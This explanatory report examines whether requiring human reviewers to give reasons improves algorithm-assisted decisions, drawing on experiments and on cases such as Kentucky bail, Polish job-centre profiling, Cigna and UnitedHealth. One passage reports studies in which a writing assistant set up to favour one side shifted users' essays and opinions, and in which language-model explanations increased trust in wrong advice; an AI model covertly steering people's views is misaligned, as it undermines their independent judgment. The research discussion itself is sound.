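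Accountability may matter more when the aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

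Wilkins tried to create accountability without an authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others thought nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both partners' scores, but not significantly in the other eight measures, including how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. The comparison group's belief that nobody was collecting data would be unusual in an office, and it means the difference may come from being watched rather than from having to explain.

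### Telling people that they are responsible

For many employers, the easiest measure would be an on-screen notice. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested such a notice in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played hiring staff. In each of two tasks, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

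One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check the ratings. A third read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to check the dashboard, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
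|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Detailed pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased checking on some measures, including checks of the detailed pages in the first task. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, and neither text significantly improved people's choices. The groups had about 30 people each, and most participants chose at least four of the five suitable applicants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

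People who had read the notice about their responsibility agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for people with basic instructions). Kupfer and colleagues took this as a sign that the notice had made people feel responsible. But the software's records do not clearly show that they checked more. A notice may change how people describe their work more than how they do it, which would be a serious problem for an insurer that relied on reviewers' own accounts.

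The warning had a similar effect on confidence. People who received it rated their decisions higher than those given basic instructions did (4.26 versus 3.72 out of 5), but their choices were not significantly better. With all groups combined, people who checked more chose better applicants. This may be because they were more careful in general, since the extra checking prompted by the warning did not clearly help.

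Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice failed because it stressed responsibility for the decision rather than for how people made it. It also didn't name anyone who would judge the answers. Telling reviewers where a system goes wrong seems more useful than adding a second signature. Kupfer and colleagues describe another flight simulation by Skitka's group, in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. People who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to check did better than those only prompted to check.

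Accountability might also reduce selective adherence, which is a different problem from failing to check. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe repeating their Dutch school-board experiment, this time randomly making some participants accountable before they decided. They hypothesized that accountability would weaken the bias, but their conference abstract gives no result. The test would also need participants who were biased to begin with, and their earlier experiments found selective adherence among citizens but not civil servants.

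Accountants' decisions about the figures in a company's published accounts attract more outside scrutiny than its internal operating decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people usually give more weight to accurate advisers. It is less clear whether knowing an algorithm's accuracy would affect reliance in the same way when people expect scrutiny. An accountant who must defend a figure to an auditor might reject a very accurate algorithm because she can't explain how it reached the number, and her own figure could be less accurate as a result.

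### Judging before the forecast appears

A reviewer who records her judgment before she sees the forecast cannot have copied it. Experiments that use this order come closest to testing independent justification, although most ask people only for a decision, not for reasons that someone else could check.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The study compared the usual design, which showed the suggestion with an explanation, with three designs intended to make people think. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the others, they had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but this combined result does not show how much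 of the benefit came from deciding first.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A reviewer with forty files to clear would probably dislike such a design and might enter any number just to get to the forecast.

The order in which people see information also affects how they feel about their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues describe a hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues (2021), in which people who saw an automated ranking before the applicants' information were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability than people who saw the ranking later. That supports giving people time with the file first, but people who are more satisfied with their decisions are not necessarily more accurate, as the warned participants in Kupfer's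 experiment showed.

Making a judgment before seeing advice can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to find abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them spend longer on the task.

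Tetlock's model would predict this if recording an answer counts as taking a position. Having committed herself, the radiologist would then treat the AI's finding as an objection to answer. The study had only 19 participants, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests a drawback that supporters of independent reasons should take seriously. The reviewer who writes "27 days" before she sees a forecast of 17 might be wrong, and seeing the forecast first might have prompted her to notice that the patient's daughter can help at home.

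The insurer could reduce this drawback by asking for the reviewer's findings first and her decision later. Before seeing the forecast, she would record how much help the patient needs to stand, whether the patient has made progress in the past week, and who is at home. She would then see the forecast and decide. She would still have read the chart on her own, but she would have no number to defend. Tetlock and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think this would work, because people's thinking was most complex when they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. This happened only when they didn't know what their audience wanted, so the insurer would probably also have to remove the quota.

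### Written reasons, and reasons that software writes

None of these experiments shows that writing reasons makes decisions more accurate. Written reasons could still make the record more useful to the patient and an auditor, depending on what the reviewer has to write.

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper about people who delegate work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that anyone making an important decision should also state the condition that would have reversed it. The reviewer might write, "I would have granted ten more days if nobody had been at home to help." An auditor could then check her other files to see whether she granted the days when nobody was at home. Lumbroso suggests a similar test where a second reader uses the record to predict what the decision-maker would do if the facts changed.

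A stated condition adds to the test of striking out the forecast, because a reviewer can pass that test with facts that never influenced her. The condition is harder to fake across many files, because it commits her to decisions an auditor can check. If she has used up her overrides, the honest condition would be "I would have granted the days if the quota had allowed it", and the auditor would learn more from that than from any clinical reason she could find.

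Lumbroso accepts that people can invent a condition, but argues that an invented condition can at least fail a check. His main examples come from his own software projects and have no comparison group, so they illustrate the method but do not show that it improves decisions. He also uses the Virginia sentencing study to show what can go wrong when reasons are left out. The state counted how often judges followed the risk score but did not ensure that anyone could examine each judge's reasons for departing from it. The racial pattern in those departures became visible only when economists analysed the sentences together.

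If the insurer asks software to draft the reasons, it will get full paragraphs in every file but learn little about what its reviewers thought. The drafts may also affect the reviewers' decisions, since explanations can make people trust wrong advice, as Green warned. Lumbroso cites two studies that found this effect, one by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and one by Kim and colleagues (2025) on explanations by language models. A fluent paragraph supporting a 17-day stay could therefore make a reviewer less likely to notice that 17 is wrong.

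Helping to write the reasons may not protect a reviewer from a writing assistant's influence. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. They were writing about a general question, without a patient's chart that might have contradicted the assistant. But a reviewer who edits a draft refusal could be persuaded in the same way, and then sincerely report that the reasons are her own.

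Drafting software could also help, because it can search an eighty-page chart for facts that a reviewer would miss in twelve minutes. Kim and colleagues found that people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. The insurer could therefore have the software list the facts for and against a refusal, each with a page number, without recommending a decision. The reviewer would check the pages and write the reasons herself.

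The insurer could compare these arrangements by randomly assigning reviewers to write their own reasons, edit a draft supporting the forecast, work from a list of facts with page numbers, or sign without giving reasons. All four groups would receive the same seeded files, and physicians who had not seen the forecasts would judge whether the written reasons supported the decisions. If reviewers who edited drafts produced the most convincing notes but corrected the fewest wrong forecasts, the insurer would know that it could not judge its decisions by the notes in its files.

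## What happened where rules required reasons

The insurer's reviewers are invented, but lawmakers, researchers and companies have put real officials and doctors in similar positions. Kentucky and Poland required officials to give a reason only when they departed from an algorithm's output. A trial in American clinics asked doctors to justify doubtful prescriptions, with no algorithm advising them. Reporters and patients have accused two health insurers of having staff deny payment or care while giving them little time or freedom to consider each patient.

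### A few words on the telephone

Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. By 2011 the formula was a checklist. A court officer added up points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear, and converted the total into a risk level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The officer then telephoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes.

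In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Lawmakers were asking for a large change, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been granting release without money in only 32%. Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law. Release without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, so judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

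Part of that rise may have come from the scores themselves. The law also made officers tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. To isolate the recommendation, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk:

| | Gap in release without money between defendants just below and just above the line |
|---|---|
| After the law | 13.7 points |
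| Before the law | 6.1 points |
| Difference | 7.6 points |
| Difference, allowing for judges who had not used the risk level before | 6.2 points |

The gap before the law reflects the "moderate" label and the higher rate of felony convictions among people just above the line. Subtracting that gap leaves the effect of the recommendation. Of defendants just above the line, 16% were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40%, somewhat less than the 50% that Ozer and colleagues cited.

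Most judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. That supports Albright's suggestion that they followed it because they expected less blame for mistakes. Albright cites a similar result from American immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. But the authorities changed the predictions at the same time, so that case is harder to interpret.

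The requirement to give a reason could also have contributed to the change in Kentucky, because it was introduced along with the recommendation. A judge might have followed the recommendation to avoid explaining herself. This probably accounts for little of the change, since saying "flight risk" takes about a second, but Albright's figures cannot separate the effect of the requirement from that of the recommendation.

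In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the change in bail only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial, and that the increase shrank as judges went back to their old habits. Failures to appear and arrests for new crimes also rose. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky's judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

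The law therefore changed decisions, at least for a time, but the required reasons did little to restrain overrides and did not produce a useful record. The court data Albright used do not include what judges and officers said to each other, so nobody can use them to check whether "flight risk" was true of a particular defendant.

Kentucky later removed the judge from some decisions through a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The programme covered different defendants from the 2011 law, so the results are not directly comparable, but they support the view that a default has more effect when officials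 cannot override it.

### The same reason in every county

Before the 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be released this way. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of such releases by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

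If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get release without money, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw many Black defendants changed their decisions less, for defendants of either race. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

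An invented example shows how this can happen. Two judges each release 30% of defendants without money bail. The first works in a county with 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, and the second in a county with 500 of each. After the law, the first judge releases 50% and the second only 35%. Each judge releases Black and white defendants at the same rate, but across the two counties, about 45% of white defendants are now released without money bail, compared with 37.5% of Black defendants.

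This doesn't rule out prejudice, since a judge might be stricter with everyone because many of the people she sees are Black. But it makes the pattern very hard to detect from one judge's reasons. A lawyer who read every reason the second judge gave would find nothing that distinguished Black defendants from white ones. Finding the pattern requires comparing judges, as economists did in Virginia.

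### Six changes in a thousand

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Policymakers presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient", according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. GISWatch reports that each piece of information scored from 0 to 8 points and the algorithm chose the profile from the total. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The one about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to an article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG. About 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more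 likely to get the third profile, which reduced their chances of help.

Clerks could change a profile if they had grounds to. The rate usually reported is 0.58% of cases. According to accounts of the system, changes were rare because clerks had little time, some believed the computer was objective, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they had to defend a change.

They probably did not simply agree with the results. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But an office can find a system useless without knowing which of its results are wrong. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that Polish law did not describe how the algorithm chose a profile, and that the method existed only in the software. A clerk who does not know why the algorithm gave a woman the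 third profile will find it hard to explain why she should have got the second.

The reported share may also miss some changes. If a clerk thought a profile was wrong, she could go back to the interview and choose a different obstacle from the list of 22. The computer would then produce a new profile, and the records would show that she had followed it.

Poland, like Kentucky, asked officials to give reasons only when they departed from the algorithm. Kentucky's judges departed from it in about half of the cases it covered, but Poland's clerks did so in fewer than one in a hundred. The judges were elected, had long decided bail for themselves and faced no penalty for an override, whereas the clerks had supervisors. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, likewise finds that the way clerks oversaw the algorithm depended on policy, the organisation, professional norms and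 the technology, while earlier research had focused on the limits of human thinking.

It is impossible to tell from Poland's record how much requiring a reason mattered, because no comparison group of clerks could change profiles freely. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation that examined statistics from 100 labour offices, wanted unemployed people to have a right to appeal. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have decided in law what data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the profiling ended in 2019. A formal objection to the government's authority therefore did more than the clerks' power to change individual profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) also traces discrepancies between the algorithm and the law, which no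 clerk could have fixed by changing a profile.

People who have to justify overriding an algorithm sometimes still do so when it is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a family, and they need a supervisor's approval to override some high scores. For a time, a technical fault made the software show incorrect scores. Researchers later found that staff had been less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when they needed approval. Staff also had the caller's report and the family's records, so they could check the score against other evidence.

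### A note in the patient's record

Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, but doctors often prescribe them. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether asking doctors for a reason would reduce these prescriptions. The 18-month trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

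In some practices, a clinician who tried to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection saw a prompt for a written justification. The text went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record read "no justification given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

The researchers also tested a screen that suggested other treatments, and monthly emails that compared clinicians with their best-performing colleagues. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the measures. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where guidelines advised against them.

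| | Start of trial | After 18 months | Change compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (not significant) |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in the control practices. Those clinicians had also received some training and knew they were in a study, and doctors may have been prescribing fewer antibiotics generally. The justification prompt reduced prescribing by a further 7 percentage points, or about 70 prescriptions per 1,000 such visits. This is good evidence that having to write a reason changed what doctors did, as well as what they recorded.

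The effect weakened once the prompts stopped. In a 2017 follow-up, Linder, Meeker and colleagues reported that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification practices and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. The prompts seem to have worked mainly while doctors expected to see them, and not to have created a lasting habit.

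Fewer prescriptions are an improvement only if the patients did not need them. In practices that used both the justification prompt and the comparison with colleagues, about 1.4% of patients came back within a month with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.4% in the control practices. The other groups showed no such increase. The numbers were small, but they are a reason to check what happens to patients when a rule makes one decision harder. Because the trial counted visits by diagnosis, a doctor could also have improved her figures by recording a different diagnosis.

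The insurer could copy the prompt fairly easily. When a reviewer clicked "refuse", the software would ask her for a reason and send it to the patient's own doctor. If she could not think of one, she could still grant the days. Judging by the trial, she would probably refuse less often.

It is much less certain whether she would make fewer *wrong* refusals. The researchers could use guidelines to count an antibiotic prescription for a cold as a mistake, since antibiotics do not help a cold. There is no such guideline for how many days an 81-year-old needs after a broken hip. The clinicians had also just examined their patients, and many probably knew that an antibiotic was unnecessary but wanted to satisfy patients who had asked for one. The prompt gave them a reason to act on what they knew, but a reviewer who hasn't opened the chart lacks that knowledge.

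The reviewer also has a forecast, which the clinicians did not. A doctor with no good reason for an antibiotic had to invent one or leave an embarrassing note. The reviewer can write that patients like this one usually go home within 17 days, which sounds like a reason but takes no thought. If the insurer accepted such notes, requiring reasons could have a much smaller effect than it did in the trial. The clinicians also had no quota that penalised them for cancelling a prescription.

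### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused payment for tests and treatments. Their article for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drew on company documents and former employees. A system called PXDX checked each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign refusals in batches.

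According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed about 60,000 refusals in a month. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty refusals at once took ten seconds, and that doctors did not open the patients' files.

Cigna disputed this account, saying that PXDX was a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The timing matters when comparing Cigna with the hip patient's insurer, because a patient whom Cigna refused had already had the test, though she may have had a bill to pay.

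Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that the company had evaded its duty to have a doctor consider each insurance claim. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, including a legal claim based on insurance plans that said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge was deciding whether the alleged conduct, if true, would break the law, not whether Cigna's doctors had failed to read the files.

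If the reporting is right, Cigna complied with a requirement for a doctor's signature without changing how it decided claims. The signatures made the record less accurate, because anyone who read a refusal would have thought a doctor had considered the claim.

### The forecast in the nursing home

The case of the invented hip patient resembles a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a model called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. UnitedHealth said the model was only a guide and that the company's medical directors followed Medicare's rules when deciding on coverage.

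Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used the nH Predict model in place of doctors' judgment and had known that the model was wrong 90% of the time. The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Those two figures are not enough to calculate the model's error rate. Out of 1,000 patients refused, about two would appeal, usually successfully, and nobody would re-examine the other 998 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals could be far lower than 90%. It could still be high, because many patients in nursing homes are too ill to appeal.

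A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 refusals by the 15 largest Medicare Advantage companies from one week in June 2019. Its reviewers found that the companies should have approved 13% of the requests because they met Medicare's rules. But the sample covered every kind of care and did not show which refusals involved an algorithm.

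In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law took precedence over them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court can ask whether they did. Tunheim did not decide whether the nH Predict algorithm had replaced the staff and physicians.

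In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee published some of UnitedHealth's figures. The company's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The subcommittee did not isolate the effect of the model. UnitedHealth could also have changed its criteria or received more requests for care that it did not cover.

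### After the rules on medical review

If Medicare Advantage plans had been refusing care on weak grounds, the medical-review rule that took effect in January 2024 should have reduced refusals, or at least made the remaining ones harder to overturn. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, has published figures for requests that patients or doctors made before treatment:

| Year | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded, fully or partly |
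|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

Plans refused a larger share of requests in the first year of the rule than in the year before, and patients who appealed won about as often as before. These figures give no sign that the rule improved decisions, but they don't show that it failed, because refusals might have risen further without it. The figures also combine nursing care with scans, drugs and everything else that needs approval, and plans change which treatments need approval from year to year.

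Medicare would provide better evidence if it published, for nursing home cases alone, each plan's refusals and how many days each stay differed from the forecast. If the rule worked, stays should have followed the forecast less closely after January 2024. A fall in refusals without that change might only mean the company had set its model to forecast longer stays.

### What a reason costs

Suppose an insurer gives a reviewer 240 files in an eight-hour day, or two minutes for each file. If reading the chart and writing a proper reason takes ten minutes for each file, she can finish 48 a day, and the insurer would need five reviewers to do the work that one does now.

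At Cigna's reported pace, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full time for the two months. No insurer could require reasons like this without hiring more doctors. A rule that requires reasons but doesn't limit caseloads therefore leaves reviewers to write shorter ones.

The insurer could cut the cost by requiring reasons only for refusals. If a fifth of the 240 files end in refusal, those 48 files take 480 minutes. If an approval takes one minute, the other 192 files take 192 minutes. The total is just over 11 hours, so the insurer would need about 1.4 reviewers instead of 5.

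This would also make refusing more work than approving. A tired reviewer might then approve care that a patient does not need, just as a reviewer who must explain only her overrides might follow a bad forecast. The insurer would have to decide which mistake is worse. A good argument for putting the extra work on refusals is that they take something away from patients who may not be able to contest them.

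Whether ten minutes is too expensive depends on what the reviewer is deciding. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, each reason costs $30. That could be more than the price of a blood test, and an insurer might do better to pay for the test without any review. But if a nursing facility charges $400 a day, two more weeks cost $5,600, and spending $30 to check whether the patient can stand adds little to that.

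The hip patient's reviewer has more time than this, with twelve minutes for each of forty files. But if writing the reason took ten minutes, she would have only two left to read an eighty-page chart. Unless she had fewer files or a shorter form, the rule would leave her too little time to find the facts.

### Wisconsin and Europe

Wisconsin's judges have had to give reasons apart from the risk score since *Loomis* in 2016, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after study of the ruling. The law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan argue in *Judging Risk* that debates about whether risk scores are accurate or biased have neglected how judges use them. They found that judges in Virginia varied greatly in how they used risk assessments at sentencing.

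Researchers could evaluate *Loomis* with existing court records by comparing offenders with similar crimes and histories but different COMPAS scores, and measuring how much the scores affected their sentences before and after the July 2016 ruling. If the scores had less effect afterward, the ruling changed decisions, but if they had the same effect and the transcripts contained more reasons, it changed only what judges put on the record. The comparison would work only if judges saw the scores in both periods, and some courts may have stopped using them.

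The AI Act's human oversight duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of them to examine. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, but most of the evidence about it comes from individual cases. In one, drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its software had flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers more about how it had made the decisions.

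The Dutch judges therefore examined what the reviewers had done, rather than accepting their involvement as proof that a person had made the decision. The ruling gave the drivers information they could use to dispute the accusations, but it did not require Uber to have grounds for deactivating them that were independent of the software. We also can't tell from one ruling how often reviewers at other companies do better.
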